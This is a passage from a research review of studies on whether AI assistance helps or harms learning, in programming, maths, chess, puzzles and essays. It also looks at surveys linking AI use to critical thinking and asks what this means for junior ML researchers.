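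In the first experiment, with 107 students, students with AI improved by 5.4 questions from pre-test to post-test and students without it improved by 4.8. In the second, with 69 students, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both correspond to an effect size (d) of about 0.2 in favour of AI, but with groups of this size the 95% intervals extend down to a loss of roughly 0.2. A loss as large as the one in the Trio experiment is therefore unlikely for these learners, though a small loss or a moderate gain is possible.

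The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copy and paste in the first experiment, and the researchers enabled it for the second. With copy and paste, students using AI each asked for about three more solutions but did not ask for more explanations. They got through 1.7 more exercises, but among students who had got through the same number, those with copy and paste answered 1.4 fewer test questions correctly. These two effects on test scores roughly cancelled out.

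Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but understand each one less. Students who asked for explanations understood the topics they covered better, but did not have higher test scores overall. This comparison has the same weakness as the adjusted comparison in the web game. Students chose which kind of help to ask for, and someone who pasted in solutions to 15 exercises probably knew less at the start than someone who solved 15 by hand. The findings also come from exploratory analyses.

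Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, apply this result to doctoral training and argue that how students engage with AI matters more than whether they use it. That may be right, but the experiments give it only moderate support. Students with AI also overrated how much they had learned, which suggests that students can't easily judge their own progress. Those with AI who had low pre-test scores understood the topics less well than similar students without it.

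The same researchers ran a field study closer in subject to ML research, with 113 graduate students in two courses that began with Python and ended with simple machine-learning models. The researchers couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they measured how closely each submission resembled answers they had generated with it. Students whose earlier answers resembled ChatGPT's more closely got lower grades on later questions.

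To check whether weaker students were just relying more on ChatGPT, the researchers used its outages, which removed the tool at times no student had chosen. They estimated that each answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative effect is credible, but one this large is hard to believe. By that estimate, giving ten answers identical to ChatGPT's, instead of ten with average resemblance to them, would lower every later grade by about 35 percentage points, when the average grade was 95%.

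*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies of learning to program, with 1,069 participants. It found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations from AI, but the 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.47, is too wide to show whether AI helps or harms learning. In three of the ten studies, the AI group could also use AI in the exam, so those studies measured assisted performance. Whether the exam allowed AI best explained why results differed. Only four of the studies were experiments, and all date from before 2026.

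### Practice records from Codeforces

Most of these studies lasted between an hour and a few weeks, but *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers practise algorithm problems and enter contests that give them a chess-style rating.

The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably produce. A programmer working without AI typically submits a solution, sees it fail, finds the bug and tries again. An AI-generated solution often passes on the first attempt, and when it fails, the user may not be able to fix unfamiliar code quickly. Yao's "signature" combines three measures: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer retries within 30 minutes of a failure.

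Yao then compared users linked to the rosters of two elite contests with all other users. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics is for school students. Both normally hold supervised, in-person finals, prohibit AI and require entrants to qualify.

Among users with no link to these contests, those whose signature was one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a small difference equal to about 6% of the average gain. Among users linked to the rosters, there was no clear relationship between signature and rating gain. However, among ICPC contestants who had started competing after GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool, appeared in 2021, those whose practice had shifted further towards the signature were on teams that solved slightly more problems. A one-standard-deviation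 shift was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, when the average was 4.8.

Yao attributes the difference to selection. Some people let AI do their practice, while others use it alongside their own effort, and both groups can have the same practice record. People who skipped the practice are unlikely to get through qualifying rounds without AI, so most people on the contest rosters kept practising. As in the web game, good output with AI available does not show how skilled a person is, and a test without AI shows more.

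The timing offers some support for this explanation. The difference between the two groups was close to zero among people who had joined well before AI tools existed and largest among those who joined after Copilot. But the evidence is fragile:

- Practice did not shift suddenly when ChatGPT came out, and the change was largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to help. The signature may partly reflect something else.
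- Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so ratings there may include some assisted performance.
- Contestants linked to the rosters also have coaches and teammates, which could explain why their practice style matters less.
- More of them dropped out of the analysis because they stopped practising (43% against 34%). When Yao relaxed the activity requirement, a stronger signature went with smaller gains among them too.

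Junior ML researchers have usually passed a selection process too, but it may not have tested them without AI, so it is unclear which Codeforces group they resemble more.

### Newer trials, longer projects and professional teams

*AI Cosmos* (2026), a project that builds software for learning with AI, tested whether restricting the AI's help affects how much students learn. One group used an ordinary assistant, another used an AI teacher that would not give complete solutions, and a third used a system that followed the same rule but added a workbench for running and debugging code. The workbench group improved most, which fits the idea that writing and debugging code builds skill. However, only 54 of the 140 recruited students finished, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

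*Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that students in a software project course who wrote code without AI understood it well throughout. The heaviest AI users understood very little of their code in the middle of the project, but their understanding improved towards the end, after instructors pointed out the problem. Some teams improved while still using AI heavily, and others cut back. Students chose how much AI to use, so the report can't isolate its effect, but it suggests that students can recover from poor understanding in the middle of a project if someone notices it.

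People on professional teams may have less reason to return to code they don't understand. Developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described accepting code because it worked and putting off understanding it. When nobody could understand a bug, some gave it back to the agent and relied on tests to check the repair. This lets the project continue, but the developers still don't learn how the code works.

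The review *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) found similar complaints across 76 practitioner sources, including lost expertise and less shared knowledge within teams. These are practitioners' own accounts rather than test results. They make it plausible that the gap Balepur and colleagues measured in students also occurs at work, but they don't show how large it is or whether it grows over months of using agents.

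## When AI help builds skill and when it replaces practice

In the programming experiments, people who had AI write their code often understood it less well than people who wrote it themselves, but some who asked the AI for explanations did well. One explanation is that AI help builds skill as long as the learner still works through the problem, and does harm when it replaces that practice. This explanation isn't specific to code, so it should apply to other subjects too.

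Researchers have tested AI help in mathematics, reading, chess, logic puzzles and essay writing, and then measured what people could do without it. The participants were schoolchildren, undergraduates and members of the public rather than ML researchers. The results can show how AI help affects learning in general, but not how large its effect on research skill would be.

### A tutor that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

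*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised on assigned problems, and everyone then sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

The researchers assigned each class to one of three ways of practising. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had a tutor built on the same model, with instructions to ask what the student had tried and to give hints but never the full solution.

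An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores. On the practice problems, students with books averaged 28 out of 100. The ordinary assistant raised this by 48%, to about 42, and the hint-giving tutor raised it by 127%, to about 65. On the exam, students with books averaged 32, and those who had practised with the ordinary assistant scored about 5 points (17%) lower. The effect size for this drop is just under 0.2, much smaller than the 0.74 in the Trio experiment. The 17% in the Trio experiment measures something else.

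Students who had practised with the hint-giving tutor did about as well on the exam as those who had practised with books. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 2, so the hints removed most or all of the harm. But they didn't clearly improve exam scores, even though these students had more than doubled their practice scores.

Besides the hints, the tutor may also have done less harm because teachers gave it the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. The ordinary assistant had neither, and when the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. Its users may have learned less because they copied its answers, because many of those answers were wrong, or both.

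Bastani and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by checking whether students did worse on exam problems when the assistant tended to get the matching practice problem wrong. They found no clear sign of this for logic errors and only weak evidence for arithmetic errors. They conclude that students were using the assistant as a crutch, and the most common message to it did simply ask for the answer. However, the estimated loss in their regression is only 3.5 points on problems the assistant always got right, and it isn't statistically significant. Copying probably explains much of the harm, but a more accurate assistant might have caused less harm.

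### Giving up after the AI is gone

AI help might also make people less willing to keep trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 US adults recruited online. Participants solved fraction problems in two of the experiments and answered reading questions in the third. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, the model already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

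The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip a problem, and neither skips nor wrong answers affected their pay.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: no-AI group | Effect size (d) | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | −0.45 | 20% | 11% |
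| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | −0.20 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | −0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach three by copying. This removed many weak participants from the no-AI group and very few from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI was available. The effect fell by more than half, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant (p = 0.239). The evidence for lower scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that people gave up sooner.

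In the second experiment, 61% of AI users said they mainly wanted answers. They later solved 65% of problems on their own, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the no-AI group. This fits the idea that people learn by doing the thinking themselves, but the participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups of AI users may have differed in other ways.

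The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the later problems, compared with 77% for the no-AI group. Both groups had practised without AI, so the difference probably reflects the kind of people who chose not to use it. The groups' scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly, but that test had only three easy problems and could have missed differences in skill or motivation.

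These participants could mostly do fractions already, and the session took about 15 minutes. The experiments show what happens just after people lose a tool, rather than how they acquire a new skill. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. If it does, it would matter for junior researchers, because finding the cause of a failed training run can take many attempts.

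### A button that reveals the best chess move

Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani's longer study followed more than 200 chess-club students through 12 weeks of training. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, students played against a chess program set to their level. At important moments, the app alerted them that a strong move existed without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed and explained the one they had missed.

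The researchers randomly gave one group of students an extra button that revealed the best move at any time. Students with the button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

Students pressed the button about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. They knew this was bad for their chess, and one pointed out that the button wouldn't help against human opponents. Having the button did less harm to students who had spent more time on chess before the study, but it did no less harm to stronger players than to beginners.

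This is good evidence that easy access to solutions can reduce learning over months. But every student had AI alerts and feedback, so the trial can't show whether students with the button learned less than they would have with no AI.

Students with the button also played 24% fewer training games. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, this alone would cut a 64% gain to about 49%, which is a little under half of the gap. This rough calculation suggests that the button reduced both how much students practiced and how much they improved per game.

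The losses came mainly from requests about positions that were difficult for a student but within reach. Asking about very easy or impossibly hard positions made little difference. This fits the idea of desirable difficulties, but students chose when to press the button, so this part of the comparison was not randomized.

### Charging for help with logic puzzles

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of AI help to try to change how much people relied on it. They analysed data from 124 US adults with university degrees, who used five clues to put six objects in order. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes under one of three randomly assigned conditions, then alone again.

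One group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI for the correct position of one object. Each request deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points, and a solved puzzle earned one point. The AI was always right, so wrong answers from it could not explain any harm.

People made an average of 6.7 requests at the low price and 3.3 at the high price. Between the two periods of working alone, their skill, measured as objects placed correctly per minute, rose by 1.95 without AI, 1.66 with expensive AI and 1.32 with cheap AI.

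We would expect this order if AI replaces useful practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap AI and no AI has only p < 0.10 on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the direction the researchers expected. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. Final accuracy was similar in all three groups, and the clearest difference was that people who had been given cheap AI worked more slowly.

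Wu and colleagues also measured how much of the middle period each person spent working before asking for help. People who worked longer before asking improved slightly more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. This supports looking at what people do before they ask as well as how often they ask. However, the interval around the estimate barely excludes zero, and people who work longer before asking may differ in other ways.

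### Trials in which AI help improved later work

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chat assistant. In supervised computer labs, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the US each had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and most came back about a week later for a longer one.

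On the first test, students without AI averaged 56%, and those who had been allowed to use it scored 6.7 points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. The essays they wrote alone in that second session were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the gain in overall quality was not statistically significant.

Students in both groups spent about the same total time learning. Those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading and searching for information, which probably explains part of the gain. They were also more likely to cheat on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for roughly a third of the immediate gain.

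About half of the AI users mainly worked with it, for example by asking for explanations, and about a third mainly had it do the work. A week later, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a test than students without AI, and the second group scored 0.19 higher. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two are too close to show that one way of using AI was better. Fan's summary of the trial says that students who generated text lost their gains once the AI was gone. That is true of their essay quality, but their test scores give no sign that they ended up worse than students who never had AI.

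Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested whether students should think for themselves before getting help. At a university in Berlin, 334 students had 25 minutes to study an economics text, then took a test and were paid for correct answers. One group had only the text. Another could ask an AI tutor about it throughout, and a third could use the tutor only after reading alone for ten minutes.

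The researchers expected students to benefit from having to read before they could use the AI tutor. But students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations above those without AI, while students who had to wait scored 0.13 above, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two AI groups was borderline (p = 0.066). Students who had to wait sent many questions as soon as the tutor became available, whereas the others used it gradually as they read. Making people work alone first doesn't guarantee that they do more useful thinking.

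Other trials gave learners help that left much of the work to them. Fan describes an experiment in which 968 adults practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports a study of mathematics help with 274 participants. Those who received AI-written help had learning gains of 17%, compared with about 2% for those who received no help.

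In an older example, research cited by Yao found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. These players still had to choose every move because the computer took the opponent's place, whereas the button in the chess trial supplied the move.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that customer-support agents who had worked with an AI assistant kept some of their improvement when the assistant went down. Contractor and Reyes cite this research as evidence that AI helps workers learn. But customers often bring similar problems, so an agent can reuse a remembered answer. Research problems repeat less often, so a junior researcher may get less from remembering what the AI suggested last time.

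### Why the results point both ways

Much of the disagreement may come from which part of the work the AI took over, and whether the later test measured that part.

| Trial | What the AI could do for people | What they later did alone | Effect of AI help on later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary assistant | Solve maths problems | Solved similar problems | Loss of about 0.2 SD |
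| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve fraction problems | Solved more fraction problems | Loss of 0.20 SD |
| Chess trial, extra button | Choose the move | Played without help | 30% improvement instead of 64% |
| Contractor and Reyes | Draft an essay and explain the topic | Answered questions about the topic | Gain of 0.27 SD |
| Fischer and colleagues, open access | Explain a text | Answered questions about the text | Gain of 0.34 SD |

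When people lost skill, the AI could do exactly what they later had to do alone. In the trials where people gained skill, the AI could explain the material, but students still had to understand and remember it. Even if a student at Middlebury had ChatGPT draft the essay, the student still had to answer test questions about the topic, and spending less time on writing left more time for reading.

A person can let AI do a lot of work without losing much of a skill, as long as they still do the part that builds that skill. A junior ML researcher who has an agent format the figures for a paper probably loses little research skill, but one who uses it just as much to diagnose every suspicious test score misses the practice of diagnosis.

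This doesn't explain every result. In *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, Barcaui (2025) had undergraduates study AI and machine learning, a subject close to what junior ML researchers have to learn, either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. Like Contractor and Reyes, he then tested their knowledge, but the ChatGPT group scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later, according to Fan. The two studies could have reached opposite results because of the longer delay, how students used the AI, or how much effort they put in.

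How people use the time that AI saves may be especially important. The Middlebury students had no better use for that time, so they spent it on the same topic. Outside a lab, people can stop earlier. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes an observational study in which students' average time per homework assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes after they started using AI. Their homework scores rose by 18% within six months, while their scores on closed-book exams fell by 20%.

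Those students chose when to start using AI, and the estimates assume that they would otherwise have progressed like students who had not yet started. Still, the fall in study time shows why a benefit in a lab might not carry over to ordinary work. Contractor and Reyes make the same point about their own trial and don't conclude that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

Combined with those of 13 other randomized experiments, these results show an average learning gain of 0.18 standard deviations. This is evidence against the claim that AI help generally harms learning. The average is less useful for predicting a particular tool's effect, because it includes guided tutors and classroom programmes as well as ordinary chat assistants.

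### What would test the explanation

The trials provide good evidence that the kind of help can change what people learn, but weaker evidence that it does so by changing who does the thinking. None of the studies Fan reviewed randomized the mental work people do. Hints may lead a student to think more, but a tutor that gives hints may also be more accurate or hold the student's attention longer. The six patterns of use in the Trio experiment can't show whether the mental work made the difference, because people chose how they used the AI. The claim that engaged use protects learning is therefore plausible but not established.

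One way to learn about A is to randomize something that encourages people to do more or less of the work themselves. If this encouragement affects skill formation (ΔK) only by changing A, we can estimate:

effect of A on ΔK = difference in average ΔK between the groups ÷ difference in average A between the groups

In the puzzle experiment, we can use the number of requests as a crude stand-in for A. Lowering the price raised the average number of requests by 3.34 and reduced the improvement by 0.34 objects per minute. Dividing −0.34 by 3.34 suggests that each extra request reduced the improvement by about 0.1 objects per minute.

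This number is unreliable. The difference in requests was uncertain (t = 1.48, while a common rule of thumb is more than about 3), so we may be dividing by something close to zero. A higher price could also make people try harder for reasons unrelated to how often they ask. And the number of requests is a poor measure of how much someone thought before or after making them.

Fan proposes a larger experiment that randomly assigns people to receive answers, hints, feedback on their attempts, or an evaluation of those attempts, all from the same model. Researchers would record who did the planning, generating and checking, then test people later on new problems without AI. This would show which kind of help works best, but it wouldn't prove that the mental work caused the difference, because people would decide how to use the help. Fan therefore suggests also varying how people use a single,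 fixed interface.

An experiment with junior ML researchers could use a set of faulty training runs. All participants would have the same assistant, see the same correct diagnosis and spend the same time on each run. On a random half of the runs, each participant would have to write down a diagnosis and a way to check it before seeing the assistant's. On the other half, they would see the assistant's diagnosis first and spend the time studying it. The experimenters would read the written answers to confirm that participants had tried. A month later, participants would diagnose new faults alone, including both kinds they had first attempted themselves and kinds the assistant had explained first.

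Each junior would work under both conditions, so the experiment would need fewer people. That matters because junior ML researchers are hard to recruit in large numbers. If each person instead received only one kind of help, the usual calculation for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is:

people needed per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 400 people per group, and an effect of 0.1 about 1,600. Comparing Fan's four kinds of help would therefore take about 1,600 to 6,400 people in total.

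If juniors were better at diagnosing the kinds of fault they had first tried to diagnose themselves, that would be direct evidence that doing the thinking builds the skill. If there were no difference, the losses in earlier trials might come more from people practising less, giving up sooner or copying wrong answers. In that case, a junior could safely see the AI's diagnosis first, as long as they still spent the time working to understand it.

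## Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

In most of the experiments, people did small tasks that the researchers had chosen. Surveys can cover the work people actually do with AI, and news reports often cite them as evidence that AI weakens thinking. The two best known are from 2025, and neither focused on ML researchers or followed people over time.

### Confidence in AI and confidence in oneself

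*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI at work at least once a week, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About 72% were under 35, and 59 worked in computing or mathematics. Participants described up to three real tasks each, which gave 936 usable examples. These included a nurse's leaflet for patients with diabetes and code for a web application.

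Lee and colleagues defined critical thinking using Bloom's taxonomy, an influential list of six mental activities that education should develop. For each example, participants said whether they had thought critically. They also rated how much effort each of the six activities took compared with working without AI, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Lee and colleagues used five-point scales to measure participants' confidence in the AI's ability to do the task and in their own. In their model, each extra point of confidence in the AI halves the odds of reporting critical thinking, and each extra point of self-confidence raises the odds by about 30%. If someone had a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point of confidence in the AI would lower that to about 43%, while one more point of self-confidence would raise it to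 about 66%.

The effort ratings show a similar but weaker pattern:

| Activity | Examples with less effort | Change in effort per point of confidence in AI | Change in effort per point of self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| Understanding and organising ideas | 79% | −0.13 | +0.02 |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | −0.09 | +0.08 |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | −0.15 | +0.07 |
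| Combining ideas | 76% | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Evaluating quality | 55% | −0.23 | +0.10 |

The association with confidence in AI is statistically significant for every activity except applying knowledge. The association with self-confidence is significant only for applying knowledge and evaluating quality. Evaluation was also the activity that AI eased least often, and in 16% of examples people said it took more effort than before.

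Lee and colleagues did not test how well anyone thinks, and they state that their analysis does not establish causation. A person who reports less effort may be handing the thinking to the AI, or may be doing the same thinking with better support. Some participants also confused an easier task with easier critical thinking. Fortune (2025) nevertheless reported that the research linked relying too much on AI with weaker critical thinking, and suggested that AI might keep employees stagnant.

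Task difficulty could also explain part of the result. People probably trust AI most with easy tasks, which need less critical thinking anyway. The model accounts for whether a task involves creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for how hard it is.

The written answers are more useful for understanding why people don't check. In them, 83 people mentioned trust in the AI, 55 mentioned trivial tasks and 44 mentioned lack of time. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the AI's response, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. A junior researcher who can't yet tell a normal training curve from a suspicious one has the same problem. Only 13 people gave building their own skills as a reason for thinking critically. One of them made sure he understood ChatGPT's fixes to his code so that he could fix it himself next time. The question was open-ended,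 so more people may have cared about this without mentioning it.

### Gerlich's critical-thinking score

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich analysed questionnaires from 666 people in the UK and interviewed 50 of them. He recruited partly through social media, and the sample was unusually educated, with 48% reporting a doctorate. He concluded that people who use AI more think less critically, largely because they hand more of their mental work to tools, a habit called cognitive offloading.

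His measures are broader than this suggests. He counted virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so someone could score high on AI use without spending much time with a chat assistant. To measure offloading, he asked how often people used search engines, relied on their phones to remember things, and looked up answers instead of working them out.

The critical-thinking part of Gerlich's published questionnaire consists of eight self-ratings, such as how often people compare sources and how confident they are that they can spot fake news. Gerlich writes that the measure draws on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, but that test has people work through reasoning problems, and the questionnaire contains none. The score therefore seems to reflect how people see their own habits rather than how well they reason. Four of the eight items are also about information or recommendations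 from AI. Someone who distrusts AI would probably use it less and report questioning it more, which would create a negative correlation between AI use and the score even if AI had no effect on thinking.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Gerlich gives two different sets of correlations for what appear to be the same three variables, without explaining the difference:

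| Pair | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Gerlich also reports a correlation of −0.494 between AI use and how often people evaluate sources, so the first set may use only one of the eight ratings. His regression, which predicts critical thinking from AI use and several other variables, is more consistent with the first set because it explains 24% of the variation in scores. If the correlation were −0.68, AI use alone would explain 46% (0.68²), and adding more variables could not reduce that.

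Gerlich then used a mediation analysis, which splits an association into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that doesn't:

total association (−0.42) = direct part (−0.17) + part through offloading (−0.25)

Offloading therefore accounts for about 60% of the association. This figure fits the second set of correlations better, since the first set implies about 38%. The estimate also assumes that AI use leads to offloading, which then weakens critical thinking. Gerlich measured everything at once, so he can't check that order. He also measured offloading mostly through search engines and phones, so his measure may partly reflect a general fondness for technology.

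Gerlich's *Correction* (2025), which the journal published in September, replaces a table on how often people do deep thinking, because the original duplicated a table on critical-thinking scores. Gerlich states that his conclusions are unaffected. However, the education figures in the new table still match those in the critical-thinking table to the last printed digit, although the two tables are supposed to describe different outcomes. The age and occupation figures are also close. Both tables probably describe deep thinking, which would mean the critical-thinking table is mislabelled.

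These problems make the exact numbers unreliable, but both sets of correlations point the same way, so there may well be a real association between using AI more and reporting fewer critical habits. It is harder to determine what causes that association.

### How age could create the correlation

Gerlich's younger participants used AI more and had lower critical-thinking scores. Suppose that age has a correlation of −0.6 with AI use and 0.5 with critical thinking, and that AI has no effect on thinking at all. If we measure everything in standard deviations, someone one standard deviation older than average will typically use AI 0.6 less than average and score 0.5 higher. If nothing else connects AI use and critical thinking, the correlation between them is the product:

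−0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3

In a survey of 666 people, a correlation of −0.3 would be highly significant. A sample that large makes it unlikely that the correlation arose by chance, but a third factor could still explain it.

If we know how the third factor correlates with the other two variables, we can remove its influence:

adjusted correlation = (r − ab) ÷ √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

Here r is the original correlation, a is the third factor's correlation with AI use, and b is its correlation with critical thinking. With the age figures above, an observed correlation of −0.49 would shrink to about −0.27, so age would explain some but not all of the association.

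The age figures are invented because Gerlich doesn't report those correlations. He reports that education has a correlation of −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking. Adjusting for education alone moves the correlation between AI use and critical thinking from −0.49 to −0.42. A single factor would need correlations of about −0.7 and 0.7 to explain the whole association. That seems unlikely for any one characteristic, but age, education, occupation and attitudes to technology could together explain much of the association.

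Gerlich's regression leaves out age, even though he describes it as controlling for demographic variables. Some of its results are also hard to interpret. People who relied more on AI for decisions had higher predicted critical-thinking scores, and people who did more deep thinking had lower ones, although the simple correlation between deep and critical thinking was positive. Estimates can change sign like this when the predictors are strongly correlated with each other.

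### Reverse causation and shared errors

Causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike working through problems may turn to AI to avoid the effort. In Lee and colleagues' survey, people who generally reflected more on their work were more likely to report critical thinking when they used AI. Some of the difference between careful and careless users may therefore have existed before they started using AI.

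Self-reports can also distort a correlation when the same person reports both variables. Suppose some people want to seem like independent thinkers, so they understate how much they use AI and overstate how often they check sources. If this tendency accounted for 20% of the variation in each set of answers, it would create a correlation of −0.2 even if true AI use and true critical thinking were unrelated. Careless answers, by contrast, add random errors, which usually make a correlation look weaker than it is.

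### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic (2026) avoided part of the self-report problem by linking survey answers to records of how people used its Claude models. It launched the survey in April 2026 and sampled up to 20 sessions per person from mid-May to early June. Excluding anyone with fewer than five sessions left about 9,700 people. Around 30% worked in computing or mathematics, so the sample is closer to ML researchers than Gerlich's was, but another 23% were managers.

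In this survey, 68% said they learn more with AI, and 57% said AI had made their skills more valuable. Anthropic also calculated the share of each person's sessions in which they handed Claude a task with little further input. People who delegated more were about as likely to report learning more as people who delegated less. This seems to contradict the experiments in which delegation was associated with lower quiz scores, but Anthropic warns that the survey answers are self-assessments and do not rule out skill erosion.

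There are several ways in which delegation could reduce learning without showing up in this result:

- "Learning more" might mean picking up facts about many subjects, not becoming better at one's own job without AI.
- People who felt that Claude was hurting their skills may have stopped using it, so they would not be in the sample.
- People who delegated more were also more optimistic about their pay and job security. If the same enthusiasm raised their ratings of their own learning, it could hide a real decline.

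In December 2025, Anthropic used an AI to interview 80,508 Claude users. Kirchner reports in *AI Use* that they differed widely on whether AI helps people learn. Anthropic has also surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, a group much closer to ML research, about how they use Claude day to day.

In the 2026 survey, people in their first year of work put the share of their tasks that AI could do roughly 10 percentage points higher than people with at least 15 years' experience did. Lee and colleagues found that people thought less critically when they had more confidence in AI, so newcomers may check AI's work less often when they most need the practice. This is a guess, since it combines two different samples, and newcomers may simply have easier tasks.

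### How well people judge their own learning

The 68% figure would be more informative if people could reliably tell how much they had learned, but the evidence that they can is mixed. AI users in the Trio and web-game experiments seem to have noticed that they learned or understood less, but those in Lehmann and colleagues' experiments overrated their learning.

The timing of the question may affect people's answers. Shen and Tamkin asked people how much they had learned after the Trio quiz, when they had just found out which questions they couldn't answer. In ordinary work, people may go months without doing a task unaided, so they get much less of this feedback. To know whether they learn more with AI, they would also have to estimate how much they would have learned without it.

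Desirable difficulties can also mislead people, because useful effort may feel like a lack of progress. A junior researcher may feel that they learned a lot from an assistant's clear explanation but wasted an afternoon spent on failed attempts. AI may weaken people's self-monitoring too. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much people learned. Records of their work showed that ChatGPT users monitored themselves less.

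Fan also cites data from an online learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work but fell on supervised tests of what they had retained. A student who saw only the unsupervised scores could reasonably have thought they were learning more. These data are observational, so they can't show that ChatGPT caused the change.

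### What the surveys add to the experiments

The experiments are much better evidence than the surveys about whether AI help reduces learning, because researchers assigned the help at random. Gerlich's correlations add little. Lee and colleagues' survey is more useful because it describes conditions that short experiments leave out. In the Trio experiment, nobody else checked participants' code afterward, whereas one of Lee's participants didn't check AI-written marketing text because another part of the team did. Others in the survey had a daily quota, or knew the AI's answer was poor but couldn't get the AI to improve it.

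These accounts suggest that future experiments with junior researchers could vary factors such as deadlines, who is responsible for checking, and how much the junior trusts the AI. For example, an experiment could randomly assign juniors to see more or less serious mistakes that an assistant really made, then test whether those who saw the more serious ones checked its next answer more carefully.

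A survey could also measure learning more directly. Fan proposes linking records of AI use, with users' consent, to tests of what they can do alone. Anthropic has already linked such records to survey answers, so the main addition needed is a short test without AI, given at the start and again several months later. Comparing each person's two scores would measure change in skill, which none of these surveys did, and would control for fixed differences in ability. It wouldn't rule out every other explanation, because people who delegate more might have improved more slowly anyway.

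## From programming skill to research judgment

A test of what junior ML researchers can do without AI would have to cover more than code. The programming experiments measured whether people could find bugs, read code, explain it or extend it. A researcher also has to choose questions, design controls, notice odd results and know when to distrust a number. None of the experiments tested these skills directly, so how far their results apply to research depends on how much people develop each skill by writing and debugging code.

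### Four research skills and their programming counterparts

| Research skill | Nearest programming skill | What research adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Judging whether a feature is feasible | Judging whether the answer would teach anyone anything |
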